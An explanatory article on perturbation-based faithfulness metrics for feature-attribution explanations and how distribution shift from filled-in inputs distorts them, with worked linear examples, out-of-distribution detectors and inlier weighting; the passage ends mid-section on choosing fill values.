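# Perturbation-based faithfulness metrics and distribution shift in the evaluation of explanations

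## How a perturbation test scores an explanation

A perturbation-based faithfulness metric is a score for an explanation of a machine-learning model's output. To compute it, an evaluator takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, removes the parts that are most important according to the explanation, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. A large drop improves the explanation's score. Researchers have compared explanation methods this way since the mid-2010s, at first on image classifiers and later on text and tables. A serious weakness of this approach is that an input with parts missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may then change because the input is unusual, regardless of how important the missing parts were. Researchers call this mismatch between test and training inputs distribution shift.

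The model can be any function that takes an input made of features (pixels, words, columns of a table) and returns a prediction. A perturbation test tracks one number from the model's output, called the output score. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the class the model predicted for the original input, or that class's logit, the raw value that the classifier converts into a probability. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) holds that class fixed while the input changes. If the model first predicted "cat", the evaluator keeps tracking the score for "cat" even after another class scores higher.

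A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its importance to one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as distributing credit or blame for a prediction. Attribution methods are the procedures that compute these numbers. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the output along a straight line from a reference input to the real one. SHAP divides the output among the features using a rule from cooperative game theory, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around the input.

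Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does. It differs from plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would have pointed to. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measured both in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had highlighted the supporting evidence, and found that the more plausible explanation can be less faithful. On movie reviews, the network's attention weights (the internal weights it uses to combine the words) matched the human highlights better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention.

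The training distribution is the population from which the model's training examples came, and an input is out of distribution if that population would almost never produce it. Most models need a value for every pixel or column, so evaluators remove a feature by replacing its value. The replacement is the fill, which papers also call a baseline, a reference value or an imputation. Sarpong and Commey list the common candidates: all zeros, the population average, a draw from the training data, or something tailored to the input, such as a blurred copy of an image.

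### Why removal stands in for an answer key

Attribution methods often disagree strongly about which features mattered for a prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean an identical order, 0 no relation). Users need to know which method is closest to the truth, but for a trained network there is no known correct explanation to compare them with. Training adjusts a very large number of weights until the predictions come out right, without recording which features matter for which input.

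One substitute is human judgement. An annotator draws a box around the object, and an explanation scores well if its most important pixel falls inside. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) object in *RISE* that a network may recognise cars partly by the road beneath them. An accurate explanation will then highlight the road, which counts as a mistake because it is outside the box around the car. Human boxes are also a poor guide when the network makes an error. In one of the paper's photographs, a standard classifier detected a cow in a flock of sheep. The pixels that led to this label belonged to a black sheep, and no annotator would have drawn a box for a cow there.

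Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, add that the evidence may be the absence of something. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly because it lacks the stroke on the left, and that gap lies outside any outline of the digit. Also, when an attribution map looks wrong, the viewer can't tell whether the attribution method failed or the model really behaves that oddly. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give this as the reason attributions are so hard to evaluate.

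Testing an explanation by removing features requires no human annotator. If a feature matters to an output, removing it should change the output, and anyone who can run the model can measure that change. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) describes this change as a proxy for the feature's true influence, since a reference for the true influence is rarely available.

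### The procedure

Details vary from paper to paper, but the core has four steps.

1. Rank the features by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the top-ranked feature, or a small group of them, with the fill. Then replace the next, leaving the earlier replacements in place.
3. Run the model after every step and record the output score for the original class.
4. Plot the output against the share of features removed and reduce the curve to one number. Average that number over many inputs.

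Samek and colleagues ran the test on colour photographs, generalising an earlier version that flipped black-and-white pixels. They divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and overwrote the 100 highest-ranked regions, 15.7% of the picture, with random values. They repeated every run ten times to average out the variation these values caused. On three sets of 5,040 images, the output score fell most steeply when the regions were ranked by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, an attribution method that passes the score backwards through the network and splits it among the pixels. All five authors had also worked on that method. They argue that the test gives it no artificial advantage, because the test assumes only that good maps rank pixels by relevance and is unrelated to the rule for splitting the score.

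Each step involves an implicit choice, and in ranking the evaluator chooses between signed and absolute attributions. Some features count against the predicted class, and Ancona and colleagues saw the output rise when they hid such features. Signed ranking puts these features last, while ranking by absolute size mixes them with the supporting features, which can make the curve rise and fall.

The number of pixels changed at each step is a compromise. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) point out in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that every step requires a run of the model, so removing pixels one at a time soon takes too much computation. They add that changing only a few pixels can cause adversarial effects, in which a tiny alteration leads the classifier to make a large error. Large steps require fewer runs but give a coarse curve on which two explanations are hard to tell apart.

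The final score also has to be compared with a baseline. The catalogue of explanation metrics kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists several, and the most useful is removal in random order. Some models lose confidence quickly whatever is removed, so a steep curve on such a model is not evidence that the explanation is good. Samek and colleagues therefore plotted their results relative to random order.

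### Scores that use only the ranking

The output score on the original input x is s(x), and Tₖ is the set of k features with the highest attributions. For any set of features S, drop(S) is x with the fill replacing every feature in S, and keep(S) is x with the fill replacing every feature not in S.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores as areas under two curves. With equal steps, k = 0 to L, such an area is close to a plain average:

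deletion = 1/(L+1) · Σₖ s(drop(Tₖ)) (lower is better)

insertion = 1/(L+1) · Σₖ s(keep(Tₖ)) (higher is better)

Deletion starts with the real image and removes pixels in order of importance. If the ranking is good, the class score drops early, leaving little area under the curve. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of fill and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking makes the class score rise early.

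The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, comes from Samek and colleagues and averages the drops instead of the levels:

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σₖ (s(x) − s(drop(Tₖ))) (higher is better)

With the same steps and fill, this equals s(x) minus the deletion score, so the two always rank explanations of one input in the same order. Published values still aren't interchangeable, because Samek and colleagues fill with random noise and stop after 15.7% of the image, while Petsiuk and colleagues overwrite pixels with a constant.

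For text, DeYoung and colleagues start from a rationale R, a set of words that an explanation singles out, and use one removal in place of a curve:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(drop(R)) (higher is better)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(keep(R)) (lower is better)

Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency measures how much it loses when only the rationale is kept. A low sufficiency score therefore means that the rationale is sufficient. When evidence is redundant, a rationale can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a review contains both "excellent" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for a confident "positive". If the rationale is just "excellent", both scores are close to zero, which is good for sufficiency but poor for comprehensiveness, because "superb" remains after the removal. Both scores can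 also be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident after the rationale was removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if those words really were the reasons for the prediction.

An attribution must be converted into a rationale before these formulas apply. DeYoung and colleagues do this by taking the top-ranked words, as many as the human annotators highlighted on average in that dataset. Because any cut-off is arbitrary, they also average the scores obtained with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and borrow the name AOPC for the result. The movie-review figures above are AOPC values. On the same model, random word scores gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330, while LIME gave 0.187 and 0.093.

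DFKI treats insertion and deletion as one test run in opposite directions, since adding the most relevant features first produces the same series of inputs as deleting the least relevant first. That holds only if both use the same fill. In the original version they don't, because Petsiuk and colleagues restore pixels onto a blurred copy of the image but delete them to a constant. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which also proposes an attribution method, favors deletion because it starts at the real image and at first stays near it, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas far away. This argument applies only to the early part of the curve, since a deletion run that continues to the end also arrives at a blank canvas. The same paper finds that more spread-out attribution maps do better on insertion, which is a reason to report both metrics.

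### Scores that also use the sizes

The metrics described so far use attributions only to rank features, so multiplying every attribution by ten changes no score. Three further metrics treat attributions as predictions of how much the output will drop, so removing a feature with an attribution of 4 should lower the output by 4.

Ancona and colleagues turned this into a property called Sensitivity-n. With φᵢ for the attribution of feature i, an attribution satisfies it when

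Σ φᵢ over the features in S = s(x) − s(drop(S)), for every set S of n features.

When n is the total number of features, the condition requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output when every feature is replaced by the fill value. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement by design. None of the attribution methods examined meets the condition for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot record that two features matter only together. In practice, the test measures how closely the condition holds. For each n, it draws a hundred random sets of n features, correlates their summed attributions with the observed drops in output, and averages the correlation over a thousand inputs. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

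The choice of n affects which method scores best. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and takes the drop in output as that feature's attribution. With a zero fill, it satisfies Sensitivity-1 automatically because the test makes the same measurements. In all of Ancona and colleagues' experiments, occlusion's correlation fell steadily as n grew. On one handwritten zero, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients had changed it more. They conclude that occlusion better describes features in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better describes their combined effect.

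Faithfulness correlation is the simplest member of this family. The evaluator removes each feature alone and computes

faithfulness correlation = corr(φᵢ, s(x) − s(drop({i}))), taken over all features i (higher is better).

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* has results of this kind for LIME, SHAP and a self-explaining model. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) remove random sets of features of a fixed size and correlate the resulting drops in the model's output with the summed attributions. This is close to what Ancona and colleagues compute. Some papers call either version "faithfulness", so readers have to check which one a table contains.

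A correlation ignores scale: attributions that are all twice too large still score 1. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace it with a squared error. Let I be a random perturbation, the amount subtracted from each feature:

infidelity = average over I of (Σ Iᵢφᵢ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² (lower is better)

The sum Σ Iᵢφᵢ is the change that the attribution predicts, and the remaining difference is the actual change. The evaluator chooses I, which can replace all or some of the input features with a fixed fill, add noise to that fill, or blank out random squares of an image. Yeh and colleagues prefer squares for images, arguing that removing a few scattered pixels loses very little information when their neighbours remain.

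The evaluator's choice of perturbations largely determines which attribution scores best, as three proven results show. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the gradient, the local slope of the output. If each perturbation sets one feature to zero, the best attribution multiplied by the input is occlusion. Perturbing random sets of features drawn from a particular distribution leads to the Shapley values that SHAP estimates.

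### Three features, two rankings

The linear model f = 3a + b + 2c can be checked by hand. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0.5, its output is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. Removed inputs are filled with zero.

One way to attribute this output is to multiply each weight by the value of its feature, which gives 3 to a, 4 to b and 1 to c. The evaluator removes b, then a, then c, and the output falls from 8 to 4, 1 and 0. Another way is to report the weights alone, which are 3, 1 and 2. The evaluator then removes a, c and b in that order, and the output falls from 8 to 5, 4 and 0. The mean output after removal, which leaves out the shared starting value of 8, is 1.67 for weight times value and 3 for weight alone. Lower is better on deletion, so weight times value scores better. The mean over all possible orders is 2.67, so ranking by weight alone does worse here than a random order does on average.

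The other metrics give the following, with single-feature removals for the last three rows and the raw output f in place of a probability.

| Metric | Better | Weight times value | Weight alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (mean after each removal) | lower | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Insertion (mean after each restoration) | higher | 6.33 | 5.00 |
| AOPC | higher | 4.75 | 3.75 |
| Comprehensiveness, top feature only | higher | 4 | 3 |
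| Sufficiency, top feature only | lower | 4 | 5 |
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Infidelity, formula as above | lower | 48.08 | 0 |
| Infidelity, attributions summed directly | lower | 0 | 3.33 |

Weight times value also satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n, as it must on a linear model.

Both attributions are valid, but they answer different questions. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, a model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. With $100,000 in the low-return investment and $1,000 in the high-return one, the total is $115,000. An extra dollar would add more in the high-return investment, but $105,000 of the total came from the low-return one. The weights describe what a change in each input would do, while weight times value describes how much each input contributed to the present output. *Investigating the fidelity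 of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a work on neural networks in geoscience, distinguishes the two by their units. A sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, while an attribution in the strict sense is in units of output. Removing a feature completely tests attribution in this strict sense, which put the weights at a disadvantage.

The same difference in units explains the two infidelity rows. The formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the perturbation, so it expects slopes. Give it weight times value and it multiplies by the value a second time: for b it predicts a drop of 4 × 4 = 16 where the real drop is 4. Yeh and colleagues describe a version for attributions that already include the input, in which one adds up the attributions of the removed features directly, and they advise comparing the two kinds of attribution separately. A mix-up here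 would reverse the verdict without any error message. (Metrics can also reverse each other's rankings with no such mix-up, as Shanklin and colleagues prove.)

### What the drop has to mean

All these scores rest on the assumption that the output changed because information was removed. Samek and colleagues come close to stating this when they explain why they replace regions with random values. They count a region as highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the model's score, and they did not want to depend on one specialised way of removing information.

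The assumption is harmless in the linear example, because each unit of a adds 3 to the output whatever b and c are, and the formula works the same way at zero as anywhere else. The numbers still depend on the fill, since filling b with 4 would have made its removal appear to have no effect. A neural network lacks the linear formula's regularity. Training shaped its responses to inputs like those in the training data, so we can't know in advance how it will respond to a half-erased photograph.

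Petsiuk and colleagues ran into this problem while designing the insertion metric. If the evaluator restores pixels onto a plain canvas and the restored region happens to be oval, the classifier may assign a high probability to "balloon" because of the region's shape, even though the original picture contains no balloon. They switched to a blurred canvas, which has fewer sharp edges, and claim only that this makes the problem less severe. Wickstrøm and colleagues say it can be very hard to make sure that removal curves reflect the quality of the explanation and not the model's response to out-of-distribution inputs. Covering part of a photograph with a grey patch both removes what was there and adds a patch, but a perturbation test attributes the whole change in output to the removal.

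## How distribution shift corrupts the score, and how to detect it

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much of the drop in a perturbation test can come from distribution shift alone. They tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New copies of the network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

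The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information for 63.53% accuracy. The original network lost 76 points, of which at most 13 reflect missing information. It lost the other 63 because it could not use images of this kind.

For a single input, the measured drop splits into two parts:

s(x) − s(drop(S)) = [s(x) − r] + [r − s(drop(S))]

Here r is the output score that the remaining features justify, for instance the average output over real inputs that share those features. The first bracket is the effect of losing information, and the second is the effect of the strange input. A perturbation test measures only the left-hand side. Since r is unknown, a drop of 0.4 could come entirely from lost information, entirely from the strange input, or from any mixture of the two. The second bracket can also be negative, because a fill that happens to resemble the class raises the output.

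The second bracket depends on the explanation, so it may not cancel when an evaluator compares two explanations. Each explanation determines which pixels are removed, and therefore how strange the image becomes. One attribution method may remove a compact blob where another removes thousands of scattered dots. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, point out that insertion, deletion, infidelity and similar metrics do not check whether their altered inputs are out of distribution. The problem is still current in applied work. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists fixed-value fills among the factors that can confound a faithfulness test.

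### Where the strangeness comes from

One cause is that the fill can itself be evidence for a class. Suppose a classifier recognises black cats partly by their colour, and the evaluator fills removed regions with black. Filling in the cat removes its outline but keeps its colour, and filling in the wall behind it adds more black, which the classifier treats as further evidence of a black cat. The fill can distort the score even when the filled image is ordinary, since many real photographs have large dark areas.

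Training doesn't teach a network to treat a grey or black patch as empty, even though the patch looks empty to a person. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Back to the Baseline* with images made entirely of fill. An uninformative image should produce nearly equal logits for every class, but with most of the fills they examined, the network confidently predicted particular classes.

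Edges and mask shapes are another cause. The balloon that appeared on Petsiuk and colleagues' plain canvas was one case. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, give several more from a single photograph of a flatworm. After they blacked out square patches, ResNet-50 labelled the picture a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares they chose. The label "crossword puzzle" describes the grid of black squares rather than the flatworm.

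Replacing features one at a time also breaks the correlations between them. Suppose a loan applicant is 25 and has worked for three years. If the evaluator replaces the years of employment with the population average, say 12, the model receives an applicant who started work at 13. Both values are common in the data, so checking each column separately would not reveal the problem. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls such combinations "impossible data points".

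### Missingness bias in image classifiers

Jain and colleagues coined the term "missingness bias" for the errors a model makes because of how the evaluator represents a missing region. They measured it by comparing two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) and ViT-S (22 million). ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels and so needs a value at every position. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. It processes the tokens as a set, so an evaluator can delete some of them without replacing them.

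The test removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet validation images, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and dropping their tokens for ViT-S. It removed the patches in three different orders, which were random, most salient first, and least salient first. For both networks, the saliency rankings came from a ResNet-50 saliency map.

When half of each image was removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes, as they should be on this dataset. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which is hard to explain by lost information. Jain and colleagues checked whether the new predictions were sensible by measuring how closely they were related to the old ones in WordNet, a hierarchy of word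 meanings. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's predictions were largely irrelevant to the picture. When ViT-S's prediction changed, it tended to move to a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

In another test, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs with several labelled objects, leaving the other objects uncovered, and compared the models' predictions for those objects before and after. ResNet-50's predictions changed more when the people were blacked out than ViT-S's did when the tokens covering the people were dropped.

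Jain and colleagues' experiment with LIME bears most directly on faithfulness scores. For each network, they removed the top-ranked patches according to four rankings: LIME's for that network, LIME's for a copy trained from a different random start, LIME's for the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so an evaluator who ran this test would conclude that LIME is no better than a random ranking. On ViT-S, the network's own LIME ranking changed the predictions most, the copy's came second, and the other two had little effect.

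The tie on ResNet-50 could come from distribution shift in the test, in the explanations, or in both, because LIME itself works by masking patches and observing the output. There is evidence that the shift affected the explanations. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, the top-ranked patches agreed across colours hardly more than random selections would. ViT-S showed perfect agreement, but only because dropping tokens involves no colour. After they retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out, its own LIME explanation beat the other three.

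The main comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, so its results can't be credited to dropping tokens alone. An appendix separates the two by blacking out pixels for ViT-S as well. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced it further, so a good part of the advantage comes from the transformer. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) is consistent with this. On a vision transformer, blurring and average-colour fills gave results in line with those of the paper's own, more elaborate replacement method.

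Jain and colleagues also tried filling with the dataset's average colour, a random colour per image and a random colour per pixel, but ResNet-50's bias stayed much the same. Blurring reduced the bias but also removed less information, since a person could still roughly name the object in a fully blurred image. It is less clear how far these results extend to other models. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), which proposes a correction applied to the model's logits, notes that nobody yet knows how the bias varies with both the diversity of the dataset and the architecture.

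### Three models that agree on all real data

The trouble with correlated features doesn't require a large network. Suppose that a and b are equal in every example, and that the correct output is their common value. Here are three models:

- A = a
- B = (a + b)/2
- C = a + 10(a − b)

On any real input, a − b is zero and all three give the same answer, so no accuracy test on real data can distinguish them. At the input a = 1, b = 1, with zero as the fill, a perturbation test gives the following results:

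| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with b set to 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Drop from removing b | 0 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Output with a set to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Drop from removing a | 1 | 0.5 | 11 |

Feature b appears to be irrelevant in A, to account for half the output in B, and to push strongly against the output in C. All of these differences come from the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur.

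Training doesn't determine which of the three models we get. Each has the form w₁a + w₂b, where the weights add up to 1. Suppose gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts w₁ and w₂ to reduce the error. Because a and b are equal in every example, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so their sum moves towards 1 while their difference stays at its starting value. A starting difference of 0 leads to B, 1 leads to A and 21 leads to C. The perturbation score therefore depends on an arbitrary starting value that training never corrects. Picard and colleagues cite a similar argument by Hase and colleagues that real networks' responses to out-of-distribution inputs depend on random initialisation in a way that users of an explanation don't expect.

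The example also raises a problem for implementation invariance, a common requirement that attribution methods give the same explanation for two models that always give the same output. Manna and Sett state it for all inputs in the valid input space. If the valid inputs are those with a = b, then A, B and C must share one explanation, and the perturbation test will score that explanation differently on each model. If every pair of numbers is valid, the models differ on some valid inputs, so the requirement doesn't apply.

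### True to the model or true to the data

A good objection is that the test reveals a fact about Model C that accuracy figures don't show, so it is a mistake to call the result an artefact. Model C does compute 11a − 10b. If a faulty sensor reports b = 0, the output will be 11, and an engineer would want to know that beforehand.

Chen and colleagues examined the same disagreement in SHAP, where the user must choose how to fill in features whose values are withheld. Interventional SHAP draws those values without regard to the known features, which breaks correlations. Observational SHAP preserves correlations by drawing the values from their distribution given the known features. If a and b average zero, interventional SHAP at (1, 1) gives (a, b) attributions of (1, 0) for A, (0.5, 0.5) for B and (11, −10) for C, which match the drops in the table. Observational SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5) for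 all three, since either feature alone reveals the other.

Interventional SHAP queries the model on impossible inputs. Observational SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, as it does to b in model A. Chen and colleagues showed this with health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without body mass index, but observational SHAP still assigned importance to body mass index because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference.

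"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. To explain a refused loan, an attribution should be true to the model, because the applicant needs to know what this model responds to. Using data from an online lender, the researchers trained a linear model of default risk and set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with interventional rankings than with conditional ones. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model an interventional attribution equals the change in output from setting the feature to its average, so the test repeated the calculation that produced the attribution.

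Chen and colleagues' other experiment favours being true to the data. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A biologist would want to find those 40 genes and would have no particular interest in the fitted model. Observational SHAP recovered more of the 40, because the model had picked a few genes from each correlated group and ignored the rest. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines the two versions of SHAP in one decomposition, so a user can see both the model's own dependence on a feature and the part due to correlation.

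This dispute affects how to read some of the evidence for the confound. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset of 16 features, of which only 4 carried a signal about the label and all 16 shared a much stronger noise term. They fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they take to mean that the test gave a good score to a completely wrong ranking. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until they started removing the informative features. But the formula for the data implies that the original model did use the other 12 features. Because all 16 features share the noise, the model can use those 12 to subtract it out, and removing them brings the noise back. So the ranking isn't obviously wrong about which features the model used, even though it is wrong about which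 ones carry signal in the data.

The defence works best when someone can say which unusual inputs matter. Model C outputs 11 if b becomes 0 but only 2 if b becomes 0.9, so the effect of removing b depends on which replacement the evaluator picks. A particular replacement is justified if a sensor fault could produce it, or if an applicant could produce it by changing one column of a form. Covering a photograph of a flatworm with a grid of black squares is justified only if the model will receive such images in use. ResNet-50's classification of the covered image as a "crossword puzzle" is real behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the network classified the intact photograph as a flatworm.

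### Measuring the shift

An evaluator who wants to stay close to real data needs to measure how far the perturbed inputs are from it. The model's confidence is a poor measure, because it can be almost 100% for an input far from anything in the training data. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's confidence was 100% for a CIFAR-10 test image and 99% for a photograph of a house number, which belonged to none of the ten classes.

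They propose an energy score computed from the logits f₁, f₂ and so on, one per class:

energy(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) (higher means stranger)

Energy reflects the overall level of the logits, which is lost when they are converted to probabilities. Subtracting 8 from logits of 10, 0 and 0 gives 2, −8 and −8, which leaves the class probabilities unchanged but raises the energy from about −10 to about −2. The energies of the two photographs above were −11.19 and −7.11. Training tends to lower the energy of the training data, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Computing the score requires no extra training and no access to the inside of the network.

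Nearest-neighbour detection does need that access. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proceed as follows.

1. Run every training example through the network and save the values in the last hidden layer, just before the class scores.
2. Rescale each saved list of numbers to length 1.
3. Do the same for the input under test, and measure its distance to the k-th closest training example. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10.
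4. Treat the input as out of distribution if the distance exceeds a threshold, usually one that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs.

Papers summarise a detector's quality with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen negative one. If the positives are the out-of-distribution inputs, an AUROC of 90% means that the detector gives the out-of-distribution input the higher score in nine pairs out of ten. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

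A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many out-of-distribution images. Sun and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with images from five other datasets, and the average AUROC was 94.55% for nearest-neighbour distance and 93.05% for energy. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, nearest-neighbour distance still accepted 29% of the images from the other datasets, and energy accepted 38%. Neither detector was better on every dataset: nearest-neighbour distance missed far fewer texture images (27% against 55%), while energy missed slightly fewer photographs of places (43% against 48%). The more recent *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs of roughly 88 to 93% for both detectors on CIFAR-10 and 80 to 82% on the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

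In a perturbation test, the evaluator can compute an AUROC at every step to measure how well the detector separates perturbed inputs from untouched held-out ones. A value near 100% means that removal has made almost every input recognisably strange. Unlike in the benchmarks above, the desirable value here is near 50%, which means that the detector can't tell the two groups apart. That is reassuring only if the detector is good at noticing this kind of damage. The benchmark figures can't establish this, because the strange inputs there were whole images from other datasets, with nothing removed.

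Picard and colleagues used nearest-neighbour distance (k = 1) to track distribution shift throughout the insertion and deletion procedures. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was out of distribution, while most of the deletion score came from steps where it was largely in distribution. This supports the earlier argument that deletion is preferable because it starts from the real image. It also casts doubt on preferring insertion because it ranked attribution methods more consistently than deletion did when the fill changed. Picard and colleagues attribute that consistency to insertion's starting image, because the methods that do well are those that bring the network back to in-distribution inputs in the fewest steps.

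Detectors built from the model's own values can miss impossible inputs, as the three small models show. Suppose a and b range from 0 to 2, and the detector looks only at the model's output. At the impossible input (1, 0), A gives 1, B gives 0.5 and C gives 11. The detector would flag only C's output, because 1 and 0.5 are ordinary values. It would miss the change in B's answer, even though that answer has changed by half.

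Energy has a different problem. As an evaluator removes features, the logits tend to shrink and the energy rises. Liu and colleagues treat higher energy as evidence that an input is out of distribution, while Picard and colleagues use the decline in the logits to measure how much information a fill has removed. Both uses are reasonable, so energy alone can't separate distribution shift from the loss of information.

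### Weighting outputs by an inlier score

Once a detector has scored each perturbed input, the simplest response is to discard inputs beyond some threshold. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) object that thresholds are hard to tune and ignore differences among inputs on the same side. They keep every input and multiply the model's output for it by an inlier score between 0 and 1, a proxy for the probability that the input is in distribution.

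To compute it, they train a second network and compare its last hidden layer with a stored direction for each class. Let h be the highest of these similarities. For a perturbed image P made from an original x,

inlier(P) = (h(P) − h(grey)) / (h(x) − h(grey)), limited to the range 0 to 1.

The original image has an inlier score of 1 by definition, and a completely grey image has a score of 0. The adjusted metric, Deletion+, is the area under the curve of the output multiplied by the inlier score, and lower is still better. Training the second network took 68 minutes on a small dataset and 144 hours on ImageNet, using four graphics processors.

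Qiu and colleagues used the same weighting inside attribution methods. RISE, the method from Petsiuk and colleagues, covers an image with many random masks and combines them according to the resulting outputs; RISE+ also multiplies by the inlier score. On ImageNet, RISE+ scored better than RISE on both deletion and Deletion+. On Pascal VOC, a smaller set of photographs, the two metrics disagreed. For a ResNet-50 classifier, RISE+ scored worse than RISE on deletion (0.212 against 0.187, where lower is better) but better on Deletion+ (0.083 against 0.120). The published version, *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), presents the adjusted metric as resolving a fundamental problem with the old one. But RISE+ and Deletion+ use the same inlier score, so Deletion+ may favour RISE+ for that reason alone.

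Deletion+ can also favor an explanation for producing less natural images. Suppose two explanations both leave the class probability at 0.8 throughout, so neither has found anything important. The first produces fairly natural images, with an average inlier score of 0.9, and the second produces strange ones, with an average of 0.3. Their Deletion+ scores are 0.72 and 0.24. Lower is better, so the second explanation gets the better score. Dividing by the total of the inlier scores would make both scores 0.8, but the published formula doesn't do this.

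The weight also mixes up the two effects again, because similarity to the nearest class direction should fall both when an image becomes strange and when a natural image no longer contains a recognisable object. It also measures how strange the image is to the second network, which Qiu and colleagues built on ResNet-50 even when the classifier under test was VGG16. An inlier score can lower the influence of an output that the evaluator distrusts, but it can't supply r, the output that the remaining features would have justified.

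## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

An evaluator can also try to prevent distribution shift by choosing a better fill. A good fill removes the information that the feature carried and leaves an input similar to those in the training data.

Even for a linear model, the choice of fill can change which explanation scores best. In the earlier example, f = 3a + b + 2c output 8 at a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0.5. With zero as the fill, ranking by weight times value had a better deletion score than ranking by weight alone. Now suppose the evaluator instead fills with the features' averages in the training data, which are 0, 3.5 and 0.

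| Ranking | Output with zero fill | Mean after removal | Output with mean fill | Mean after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times value (b, a, c) | 8, 4, 1, 0 | 1.67 | 8, 7.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 5.17 |
| Weight alone (a, c, b) | 8, 5, 4, 0 | 3.00 | 8, 5, 4, 3.5 | 4.17 |

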